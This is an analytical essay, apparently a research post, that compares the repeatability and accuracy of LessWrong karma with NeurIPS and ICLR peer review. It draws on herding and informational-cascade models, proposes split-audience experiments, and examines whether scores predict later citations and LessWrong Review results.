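In the score model from earlier, a score's correlation with quality cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the rerun correlation. Squaring Stoddard's figures should therefore give a minimum $\rho$ of 0.64 for Hacker News and 0.29 for world news. As a rough check, Stoddard's method gives a correlation with quality of 0.57 for Music Lab, which implies a minimum $\rho$ of 0.32. The correlation between parallel crowds was about 0.64, twice that minimum, probably because different crowds shared some preferences that the quality estimate left out.

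The "minimum" of 0.64 for Hacker News could be higher than the true value, because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score. A chance burst of early votes would raise both an article's estimated quality and its score, which would increase the correlation between them. Two separate audiences would not share that burst. The 0.64 therefore doesn't establish that Hacker News is at least as consistent as NeurIPS, where the rerun correlation was 0.586.

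Stoddard also had to leave out articles that hardly anyone voted on. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 made it into the main ranking. Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2021), in *Judging a book by its cover*, also criticize Stoddard for omitting much of the data and concentrating on high-ranking posts. A filter should be judged on mistakes such as good articles that nobody noticed, and this method can't detect them.

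Part of the study shows how large such mistakes can be. Stoddard selected Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes, within half an hour of submission. Because they had equal votes and were about the same age, their starting positions depended mostly on what else was there at the time. Articles that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 votes, while those that started on the second page ended with a median of 5. This difference is path luck, because the starting page isn't a property of the article, and LessWrong's front page could produce it too.

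### Papers that went through both systems

Researchers submit some alignment papers to conferences and also post them on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, usually as a summary with a link. Nobody seems to have compared these papers' karma with their review scores. ICLR publishes its scores, so most of the work would be matching papers to posts.

Such a comparison would show how far the two filters agree, not how repeatable either one is. Noise in either score limits the agreement. If karma had a rerun correlation of 0.80 and conference scores had one of 0.586, the two would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.586}$, or 0.68, even if they measured exactly the same thing. A lower correlation would suggest that voters and reviewers value different things. Timing also matters, because voters who already know that a conference accepted a paper are not judging it independently.

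Conference reviews may also be a poor match for much of what the forums publish. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a planned journal for work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference. If the journal records its reviewers' scores, people could compare them with karma for the theoretical work that conferences rarely receive.

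### Why splitting the voters in half doesn't work

LessWrong could try to measure karma's repeatability from votes it already has by splitting each post's voters into two random halves, adding up the votes in each half and correlating the totals. This would be easy to do, but it would overstate repeatability.

The two halves saw the same running score, the same early comments and the same position on the page. If a post got a lucky start, both halves voted on a post that had got a lucky start. In the score model, path luck moves from the noise into the part the two halves share:

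$$\rho_{\text{halves}} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_P^2+2\sigma_E^2/n}$$

In the invented example of sixty voters from the start of this comparison, the true correlation between reruns was 0.80, but the two halves of thirty voters would correlate at 0.96. Agreement between ICLR's final scores is misleading in the same way, because reviewers give those scores after talking to each other.

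Comparing early voters with late ones doesn't help, since the late voters saw what the early ones had done.

### A test with two audiences

A proper test would have to separate the audiences before anyone votes, as Music Lab did with songs. LessWrong could randomly assign each user to audience A or B for the whole experiment. Both audiences would see the same posts, with the same titles and authors, published at the same moment. Each audience would see only its own karma totals, and its votes alone would determine the order of its front page.

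The site should divide the users with the strongest votes evenly between the two audiences, much as the NeurIPS chairs did with their area chairs in 2014. Authors should not see the two scores separately until the end, or they might put more effort into the discussion that is going better, as some NeurIPS authors did in 2021. The organisers should also decide in advance the date on which they will record karma.

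The number of posts needed depends on how different karma is from conference review. To compare two correlations, statisticians usually convert each one with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives it an error variance of about $1/(n-3)$. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from the NeurIPS figure, using a two-sided 5% test, the number of posts $n$ must satisfy

$$\left|\tanh^{-1}\rho - \tanh^{-1}0.586\right| = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-3}+\frac{1}{882-3}}$$

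NeurIPS duplicated 882 papers in 2021. The table below gives the share retained at an assumed acceptance rate of 22.7%, the rate at NeurIPS. At that rate, 0.586 corresponds to 51% retained.

| True rerun correlation of karma | Share retained | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 43% | about 300 |
| 0.65 | 55% | about 4,300 |
| 0.70 | 59% | about 270 |
| 0.80 | 66% | about 50 |

The jump between 0.70 and 0.65 comes from uncertainty in the NeurIPS figure. That figure is based on 882 papers, so even with an unlimited number of posts, a study could not reliably detect a correlation below about 0.645. A difference that small would change only about one accepted item in 25, so there is little point in trying to detect it.

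A test with 270 posts looks feasible. Kniejski found 134 crossposts on AI safety in less than seven months, and LessWrong publishes other posts on the subject too. If the test gave a correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.76. The calculation assumes that the posts vary in quality about as much as conference submissions do. It also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, so the analysis should use logarithms or ranks.

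### What the test would cost

Each score would be noisier because it would come from half the usual number of voters. In the invented example, the correlation for a post with sixty voters would fall only from 0.80 to 0.78. For a post with twelve voters and the same variances, it would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, and probably further, because one strong vote moves a small total more than a large one. The Spearman-Brown formula can't correct for this because it assumes that doubling the number of voters halves all the noise, when path luck may hardly shrink. Applied to the post with twelve voters, it would turn 0.68 into 0.81, well above the true 0.74. A better way to allow for audience size would be to split some posts between two audiences and others between four, and measure how quickly agreement falls.

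Splitting the discussion would do more harm. People read LessWrong partly for the comments, and an expert who found a mistake in a post could warn only half its readers. But if both audiences saw all the comments, the expert's objection would lower both scores, and the test would overstate how well two independent audiences agree. A compromise would be to keep the comments separate for the first few days, record the karma and then merge the threads. This would test early karma, which largely decides what stays on the front page, but not the total a post reaches after a year.

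A less disruptive option is to hide scores. Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for a fixed period since 2013, and Tausczik and Cupani used that feature to compare 68 matched communities on software and data science in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*. LessWrong could hide karma on a random sample of new posts for a few days and ignore votes when ranking them. If each post's voters were then split randomly into two halves, the halves' votes would be much closer to independent, though both halves could still read the same comments. This would measure how repeatable karma is on a forum without running totals, and only the test with two audiences would measure it for the forum people use.

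## How herding differs from arbitrariness

Even if LessWrong ran the two-audience test and karma proved more repeatable than conference scores, karma could still be the worse guide to good research. Voters who see the same total and share the same interests can make the same mistakes.

Herding can make a result arbitrary, in the sense that a rerun would change it, although people often contrast arbitrary committees with crowds that herd. A crowd that follows its first few members looks unanimous, but a second crowd with different first members may be just as unanimous in the other direction. In the score model, herding adds to path luck ($P$), while a taste that voters shared before they arrived is shared bias ($B$), which every rerun repeats.

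### How many independent voters a crowd is worth

Path luck and shared bias both make voters' errors correlate, which limits what a crowd gains from its size. Suppose that each voter's error has variance $v$ and that any two voters' errors correlate at $c$. The average of $N$ votes then has an error variance of $v[1+(N-1)c]/N$. The number of independent voters whose average would be equally precise is

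$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

When the correlation c between voters is 0.1, 50 voters are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to 9.9. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that no crowd is equivalent to more than $1/c$ independent voters, which here is ten.

In the score model, $c$ is the part of a voter's error variance that comes from $B$ and $P$:

$$c = \frac{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_P^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

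In the invented example of sixty voters from the start of this comparison, $c$ was 0.33, so the sixty were only about as reliable as three independent voters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives much higher reliability estimates for large crowds because it assumes judges' errors are independent.

The effective number describes how much an average varies. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that it doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. That depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose voters answer yes-or-no questions, each voter is right 70% of the time, and their votes correlate at 0.1. The three invented cases below all fit that description.

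| Source of the correlation | How often a very large majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Half the questions are hard (55.5% of voters get them right) and half are easy (84.5%) | 0% |
| On a tenth of questions, everyone copies one randomly chosen voter | 3% |
| On a tenth of questions, a shared mistake leaves only 26.5% of voters right (74.8% on the rest) | 10% |

*Odds Law* gives the general rule that a very large majority fails only when something the voters share leaves fewer than half of them right. A forum's most persistent mistakes will therefore be on subjects that most of its members get wrong, and recruiting more members like them won't help.

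### How a crowd can end up following two people

People can make correlated errors even if they share no bias and reason perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model in which people, one after another, adopt or reject the same option, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability $p > 1/2$ and can see earlier people's choices, but not their clues.

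The first person follows their own clue, so the second can work out what it was. If the second person's clue agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and the second person flips a coin. When the first two choices differ, the third person learns nothing from them and the process starts again. When they match, they outweigh any single clue, so the third person copies them. That choice reveals nothing about the third person's clue, so the fourth person is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

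The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

With clues that are 70% reliable, the cascade is wrong 24.7% of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps only a little. If 51 people voted on their own clues without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong 0.14% of the time. Even with three independent voters, the majority would be wrong less often than the cascade, at 21.6%.

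Cascades also start quickly. If people have clues that are right 70% of the time, the first two people start a cascade 79% of the time. Two separate crowds would reach the same answer only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. A rerun would therefore show that the cascade was noise, even though each crowd looks unanimous.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of this research, points out that the same clues can lead to opposite results if they arrive in a different order. Two good clues followed by two bad ones make everyone adopt, and two bad ones followed by two good ones make everyone reject. If the first person is known to be slightly better informed than the rest, everyone copies that person. The judges of the ancient Sanhedrin avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority. On LessWrong,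 by contrast, a senior user can cast a strong vote in a post's first minute.

### How forum voting departs from the model

In the model, a cascade can start even if people know only the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections. Karma is a similar running total, so the model resembles a forum in one important respect.

However, people in the model copy because they gain from making the right choice. A LessWrong voter gains little by matching the karma total and has usually just read the post, which is a much better clue to its quality. The model better fits the decision to open a post, when a reader has little more than the title, author and karma to judge by. This is the pattern in Music Lab, where download counts affected which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

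Readers can also choose not to vote. In the model, everyone who rejects an option does so visibly, but a reader who skips a LessWrong post doesn't change its karma.

LessWrong voters have more than two options because they can vote weakly or strongly in either direction. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that cascades usually don't form when people can choose from a continuous range, because even a small difference in someone's private information then changes what they do. But a few extra options don't always prevent cascades, and later voters see only the total.

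Voters who stick to their own judgment also make the crowd less likely to be wrong. If everyone in the model who faced a tie followed their own clue instead of flipping a coin, the crowd's error rate would fall from 24.7% to 15.5%. Some forum voters go further and vote against a total they think is unfair.

A cascade in the model lasts forever unless new information arrives, but in van de Rijt's experiment, people who could see both options eventually overturned a false lead in all seven pairs. Real voters evidently give the total less weight than the model assumes. The 25% figure therefore illustrates how a crowd can waste information, but it isn't an estimate of how often karma is wrong.

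### More consistent, less accurate

The score model can show when a herding crowd would still beat a committee. The numbers below are invented, except for the committee's rerun correlation, which matches NeurIPS 2014. Quality has a variance of 1, and a voter's individual error has eight times the variance of a reviewer's because voting takes much less care than reviewing.

| | Committee | Forum with large shared errors | Forum with small shared errors |
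|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Individual error of each judge | 2.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Individual error after averaging | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shared bias | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Path luck | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Rerun correlation** | **0.55** | **0.64** | **0.73** |
| **Correlation with quality** | **0.74** | **0.65** | **0.78** |
| Share retained | 49% | 55% | 61% |
| Share of accepted items that are in the top 22.7% by quality | 61% | 55% | 65% |

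The last two rows are based on the assumption that each filter accepts 22.7% of items, as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021. Both rows use the same conversion as the earlier yardstick, but the last row uses the correlation with quality instead of the rerun correlation.

The forum with large shared errors is more consistent than the committee but less accurate. Its sixty voters identify good work about as well as 1.9 independent reviewers would. More voters would help only slightly, because even with an unlimited number, the forum's scores would have a correlation with quality of only 0.71. The forum with small shared errors is both more consistent and more accurate than the committee, and its sixty voters do as well as 3.9 independent reviewers. But it needs about 38 voters to match the committee's accuracy, so three reviewers would still judge posts with fewer votes more accurately.

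With these numbers, the forum is more accurate whenever $B$ and $P$ add up to less than 0.5, but nobody has measured either one for karma.

The table also favors the committee by assuming that its reviewers have no shared bias. The NeurIPS experiments can't rule out such a bias. If reviewers had a shared bias of 0.3 and enough extra individual error to keep the rerun correlation at 0.55, their correlation with quality would fall to 0.65, the same as for the worse forum. The NeurIPS results are therefore consistent with the committee being either clearly more accurate than that forum or no better.

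### Reviewers influence each other too

Conference reviewers can change their scores after reading the authors' reply and the other reviews. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compared scores from before and after this stage at ACL 2018, a large conference on language processing. Reviewers raised 245 of 3,870 scores and lowered 248. The best predictor of a change was the gap between a reviewer's first score and the average of the others'. The authors' reply mattered much less. Adding features of its text to a model that already used the scores raised the model's F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.526 to 0.540.

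Gao and colleagues use the term "conformity bias" for reviewers' tendency to move their scores toward those of the other reviewers. They suggest hiding reviews from the other reviewers and leaving the area chair to weigh any conflict. But a reviewer who moves toward the others may be responding to a real strength or flaw that their reviews pointed out, rather than giving in to pressure, and the scores can't show which happened.

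*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 10% after the authors' replies in 2024 and by 9% in 2025. It shrank by 41% and 48% for papers that became orals, but by 7% or less for rejected papers. Part of this difference is probably selection, since a paper is less likely to become an oral if one reviewer keeps objecting. The timing is better evidence of herding, because many of the changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for most authors to have written a serious reply.

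Arbuzov and colleagues tested the effect this convergence would have if reviewers learned nothing from each other or from the authors. They simulated first-round scores for ICLR 2024 and 2025, then gave each simulated review the final score of a real review that had started with the same score and about as far from the paper's other scores. The simulated reviewers changed their scores much as real ones did, but without any new information about the paper.

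| | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews of a paper | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Share of selected papers that are in the top 32% by quality | 62.8% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 57.7% |

The simulated reviewers agreed with each other more but chose lower-quality papers. About a third of the papers that moved onto the list belonged there, compared with half of the papers they displaced. "Quality" here means whatever independent reviewers would agree on, including any bias they share.

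The loss probably occurred because the changes were one-sided. In 2025, reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the other reviewers' average but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above it. Papers therefore often recovered from one unusually harsh reviewer but kept the advantage of an unusually generous one. If reviewers moved toward the middle equally from both sides, average scores and the ranking would hardly change.

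Real reviewers learn things in discussion, so the simulation shows the harm of convergence without the benefit. In the actual data, the correlation rose to 0.33 in both years, so the simulated changes reproduced about three-fifths of the increase. The two NeurIPS 2021 committees agreed about as much after discussion as before, so any benefit and harm there may have roughly cancelled out.

In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether ICML 2020 reviewers showed the kind of herding that forums are prone to, in which whoever speaks first sways the rest. They chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. They randomly assigned about half of these papers to have the most positive reviewer asked to open the discussion, and the rest to have the most negative reviewer asked. They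 then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that both groups would have similar participants.

Reviewers didn't always comply with the request, but it strongly affected who spoke first. On a six-point scale, the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in one group and 2.76 in the other. If first speakers swayed the rest, papers with a positive opener should have been accepted more often. ICML accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of those with a negative opener, a difference that could be chance. The 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so a positive opener could have raised acceptance by about a point at most.

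Scores still converged by about the same amount in both groups. Reviewers who opened the discussion moved toward the average of the first scores and the others moved to balance them, so the overall average rose by only 0.01. Huang interprets this as mutual adjustment rather than deference to one dominant reviewer. The order may have mattered so little because all the reviewers had committed to a score and could read every review before the discussion opened. Forum voters don't commit to a score before they see the total.

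Stelmakh and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hofer and colleagues, in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other but no more with other pairs, so their agreement depended on how their discussion happened to go.

### What a whole community can get wrong

Peer review shows hints of shared bias. Gao and colleagues compared the wording of accepted and rejected ACL papers and found that accepted ones more often mentioned a then-fashionable method and cited work from the previous year. Reviewers may have favored fashionable methods, or the better papers may have used better methods.

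The clearest bias on forums is toward posts that everyone can judge. Karma adds up votes, so a post that 1,000 people read and 10% upvote outscores one that 100 specialists read and 40% upvote. Karma also doesn't distinguish mild interest from strong approval in a small group. With equal vote weights, 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes give the same total as 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

The EA Forum's results show this tilt. All ten of its highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community, although such posts received less than a third of that year's karma. The top posts are therefore a misleading guide to what the forum's members write and read about.

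Whether this counts as an error depends on what karma is used for. For a casual reader, a high score is a useful sign that a post is interesting and easy to follow, so breadth of appeal is part of $Q$, but for a funder who wants to find good technical work, it is part of $B$. The resulting mistakes are more often good specialist posts with low scores than bad posts with high ones. Dividing karma by the number of readers would reduce the advantage of posts with large audiences, but it would favour posts that attract only people who already like the subject.

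Forums and conferences may also focus on different aspects of the work. *Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong post, asked alignment researchers to review posts from 2021, and commenters discussed at length whether this would help. One suggested that people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum discuss whether a piece of research is worth doing much more than they discuss its methods. A researcher agreed and added that typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge the details of papers in that field. In this researcher's experience, academic reviewers usually check briefly that the problem is one their field considers important, then concentrate on the details.

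If this is right, forum users should be better at noticing that a well-executed paper addresses an unimportant problem, and conference reviewers should be better at noticing that an exciting result depends on comparison with a weak baseline.

A shared bias can also reinforce itself. LessWrong users gain voting strength when existing voters like their writing, so the strongest votes tend to belong to users whose work fits the prevailing taste. Conferences that recruit reviewers from their past authors may have a milder form of this problem, though past success doesn't give a reviewer's score more weight.

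### Do inconsistent errors do less harm?

Cortes and Lawrence preferred mistakes that vary between committees because a rejected author can then try again. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, a paper in the top tenth by quality has a one in four chance of rejection. If a second conference judged it afresh by the same process, the chance of two rejections would be a little over one in sixteen. Resubmitting would not help a paper rejected because of a bias shared by the whole field.

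Resubmission also helps weak papers. At NeurIPS 2021, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. If every such paper went through review three more times, up to 38% would get in somewhere. Each attempt would take months of the authors' time and, at three hours a review and three reviews a paper, nine hours of reviewers' time.

The second conference also has to judge independently of the first. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate cascades with a second referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. That referee becomes more likely to reject it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections is even more likely to. ICLR publishes the reviews of papers it rejects, so a later reviewer could easily find them.

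Varied errors are little better than consistent ones for someone deciding which of this month's papers to read, because that reader sees only one verdict on each. They are less of a problem for a hiring committee that looks at ten papers by one candidate, because much of the luck averages out, whereas a bias against the candidate's subject affects all ten.

A defender of forums could reply that a post doesn't need a second submission, because readers can correct the first verdict in the comments. The cascade model partly supports this reply. A cascade is based on so little information that one public clue can break it, even if that clue is slightly weaker than a typical private one. With clues that are 75% reliable, the crowd settles on the right answer 81% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that this rises to 86% if an average of one extra clue becomes public for every thousand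 people, and to 98% with ten per thousand. A comment that points out a mistake is a public clue, and readers can check its reasons for themselves.

A comment can only influence people who read it. Early voters may never come back to change their votes, and a post that has dropped off the front page may not attract a critic or a defender. Votes also decide which comments appear first, so an unpopular correction may end up far down the page. If commenters mostly discuss whether the work matters, they may miss technical errors that a careful reviewer would catch. Nobody seems to have counted how often a critical comment changes the karma of a LessWrong post.

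Comments can undo bad luck, but they are less likely to undo a bias that commenters share with voters. Correcting a shared bias takes someone with different blind spots. The researcher who agreed about commenters' weaknesses also doubted that reviews on the forum would help, because the reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers "need only tend to make different mistakes, not fewer mistakes". The researcher accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many problems.

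The same argument applies to combining the two filters. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 result that a majority can become more accurate when different groups of voters err in opposite directions, even if some of them are poorly informed. A combined score can be more accurate even if the errors are merely unrelated. In the invented example, the committee's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with quality, and the worse forum's had 0.65. If their errors were unrelated, the best weighted average of the two scores would reach 0.81, about as good as a committee of five. The gain would be smaller if many of the same people voted on the forum and reviewed for the conference.

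## Whether scores predict later judgements

Rerunning the judging can't reveal a bias that every judge shares, so measuring accuracy requires evidence from outside the original judging. For papers, researchers usually count later citations. For forum posts, the nearest equivalent is a second vote held a year or more after the first. Neither is a true measure of quality, but a filter that picks good work should at least predict these outcomes better than chance.

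### NeurIPS 2014 papers, seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014. They used the logarithm of one plus each paper's citation count because a few papers receive most of the citations. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, some only as preprints.

| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with log citations |
|---|---|---|
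| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact (yes or no) | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

The standard errors are 0.04 to 0.05, so only the first of these correlations could plausibly be zero.

Oddly, confidence was the best predictor, even though reviewers use that score to report how sure they are, not how good the paper is. The two committees' confidence scores for the same paper correlated at 0.39, so the paper itself must affect them. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also leads to more citations later.

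"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" concludes that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. The correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the accepted papers had much more similar scores to begin with. Reviewers also rejected some very influential work, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

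### How selection shrinks a correlation

Dropping low-scoring papers can lower the correlation between review scores and citations, even if the reviewers are equally good across the whole range. In a hypothetical set of eight papers scored from 1 to 8, the reviewers get the broad order right but swap neighbours, so the paper they scored 1 gets more citations than the one they scored 2, the 3 gets more than the 4, and so on. The rank correlation between scores and citations is 0.90 for all eight papers, 0.60 for the top four and −1 for the top two, because the smaller sets leave out the large differences that the reviewers judged correctly.

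For bell-shaped scores there is a formula. If the correlation in the whole pool is $r$, and selection by score reduces the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the correlation among the selected papers is

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Keeping only the top quarter makes $u$ about 0.49, which lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.27. Keeping only the bottom three-quarters makes $u$ about 0.73, which lowers it to 0.39.

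For NeurIPS 2014, the formula implies that the correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers corresponds to about 0.29 in the whole pool and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers was lower, at 0.05, but the difference could be due to chance. The calculation is rough, since the chairs did not follow the scores exactly and the 584 untraced papers may differ from the others. Still, the evidence that reviewers have particular trouble judging strong papers is weaker than it first appears.

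Another committee's scores would also look poor by this test. The correlation between the two committees' scores is 0.55 overall, but the formula gives only 0.31 among papers in the top quarter of one committee's scores.

### Newer papers

The relation is similarly weak among accepted papers at later conferences. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) compared average review scores with the logarithm of citations per month and found correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS 2021 to 2023 and 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR 2018 to 2023. The NeurIPS relation is very small but real, since each figure comes from more than 2,000 papers.

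ICLR publishes review scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the scores can be compared with citations for the whole pool. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found a rank correlation of 0.46 between scores and citation rates across all ICLR 2020 submissions. The correlation was 0.17 among papers accepted as posters, 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers, and about zero among the 155 spotlights and orals. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the 0.46 to publicity, because high-scoring papers get into the conference, which brings them readers.

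Part of the drop would happen even if acceptance brought no publicity. If ICLR accepted about the top quarter by score, the formula reduces 0.46 to 0.35 among the rejected papers, 0.25 among the accepted ones, and less among posters alone, which exclude the highest-rated papers. The 0.22 among rejected papers is well below 0.35, so acceptance probably does bring extra citations, but they may not account for the whole drop. The citations were also only about a year old, so they are a noisy measure of lasting influence.

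An unusually wide range of scores can also inflate the correlation. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used 232 ICLR 2025 submissions, chosen so that very low and very high scores were about as common as middling ones. For the 126 papers with usable citation data, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.57. Judging by the paper's estimates of reviewer noise, scores in the full sample were nearly twice as spread out as in ordinary ICLR submissions. With the ordinary spread, the same relation would give a correlation of about 0.35.

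Huang and Zhou also found correlations of 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, much higher than in 2020. But these come from only 74 accepted and 34 rejected papers, so the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 for accepted papers and 0.1 to 0.7 for rejected ones. The stretched range also raises both correlations.

Authors may be better than reviewers at picking out their most influential papers. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 to rank their own papers just after the deadline, then counted citations over 16 months. Among authors with more than one accepted paper, the papers they ranked highest averaged 27 citations and the ones they ranked lowest averaged 14. The same authors' papers with the highest final review scores averaged 26 citations and those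 with the lowest averaged 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

Papers that their authors ranked higher may have drawn more citations because the authors promoted them harder. The link held after adjusting for self-citation and for how early a preprint appeared, but those adjustments don't cover every kind of promotion. ICML had rejected seven of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Seventeen of the 22 had at least one author who ranked them first among their own papers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an author with two papers has to rank one of them first.

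### What citations reward

Citations depend partly on things that have little to do with whether a paper is correct. Hoepner and colleagues trained a simple model to predict citations for computational linguistics papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the actual counts. Huang and Zhou had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, score abstracts in sets of five. Those scores correlated with citations at 0.38, and at 0.30 after adjusting for the human reviewers' scores. Readers can learn a paper's topic and claimed results from its title and abstract, but they can't use them to check a proof.

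Citations are also subject to herding, since researchers find papers to cite in the reference lists of other papers. If reviewers and later authors both favour fashionable subjects, their shared bias makes review scores look more accurate than they are. A reviewer who marks down a fashionable but flawed paper could look inaccurate if later authors cite it often anyway.

Other measures of influence can give different answers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used the citation network to estimate how disruptive each ICLR paper from 2017 to 2025 was, meaning roughly how much it changed the direction of later work. Among 8,586 accepted papers, disruptiveness had essentially no correlation with average review score. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% against 9.5%). Either reviewers can't recognise disruptive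 work in advance or the measure doesn't capture it, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

Averaging the reviews may also lose information, because a paper that one reviewer loves and another dislikes can get the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. According to *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), highly cited ICLR papers tended to have more divided scores.

### LessWrong's second vote

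LessWrong holds an annual Review in which users vote on posts from the previous calendar year. When the practice began, each Review started at the end of the year after the posts were published, so the posts were one to two years old. The Review is meant to check whether work that excited people at first still looks valuable once the novelty has gone.

*Are we full of bullshit?* announced the Review of posts from 2024 and explained the procedure. Users first nominate posts by voting for them. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, when anyone can write a review, and those with at least one review reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of strength 4 uses 10 and a vote of strength 9 uses 45, so the points used rise faster than the strength of the vote.

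After the first Review, which covered 2018, a commenter compared posts' karma with their totals in the final vote and found a correlation of 0.36. Excluding one post raised it to 0.43. That post had a total of −140, apparently because voters did not want its author in the planned book of the year's best posts. With about 74 posts, the true correlation behind the 0.36 could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.54.

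Another commenter plotted the data and saw a fairly steady relation up to about 150 karma and no clear one above that, which they took as weak evidence of a cascade. But the narrower range of karma above 150 would make the relation harder to see anyway. Someone else thought the relation held throughout except for three outliers at the top of the ranking. A few unusual posts are too little evidence to identify a cascade.

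The LessWrong team wrote after the 2019 Review that the results of both Reviews to date had shown little correlation with karma, and took this as a sign that the extra work was worthwhile. A Review that only reproduced the karma ranking would have added nothing, but a low correlation doesn't show which vote is better, since a second vote cast at random would have correlated with karma even less. Nobody seems to have published the correlation for any later Review.

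### Who gets into the Review, and who votes

The first Review considered about 1,500 posts, so the 74 or so in the comparison were roughly the top 5%. Later Reviews have been just as selective. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists 168 finalists from 5,330 posts, and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* counts 209 posts, out of 6,264, that had a review and a positive vote total.

This selection is harder to correct for than a cutoff on review scores. People may nominate a post because its high karma made it memorable or because they still think highly of it, and selecting on both karma and later opinion can turn a positive correlation negative. Suppose the two correlate at 0.50 across all posts, both follow the same bell curve, and nominators choose the 5% of posts with the highest sum of the two. Among those posts, the correlation is −0.41, because a post with modest karma can only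 be chosen if people later think very highly of it. Real nominations are much less systematic, but the observed 0.36 could still come from a considerably stronger correlation across all posts.

Other features of the Review raise the correlation. Many of its voters voted on the posts when they were new, and they can see the karma. They are also more likely to have read the popular posts, and people mostly vote for posts they have read. The two votes share a weighting system. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, LessWrong multiplied each of the 363 voters' votes by the strength of that user's strong vote, so the users with the most influence over karma also had the most influence over the Review's results.

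The outcome also depends on which part of the community votes. In the 2020 Review, the top-ranked post among all voters was a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19. Users with at least 1,000 karma and Alignment Forum members both preferred a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive. The rest of the top ten was nearly the same for all voters as for those with at least 1,000 karma, but some agreement was inevitable because the first group includes the second. In the 2018 Review, a technical alignment post moved into the top ten when only Alignment Forum members' votes were counted.

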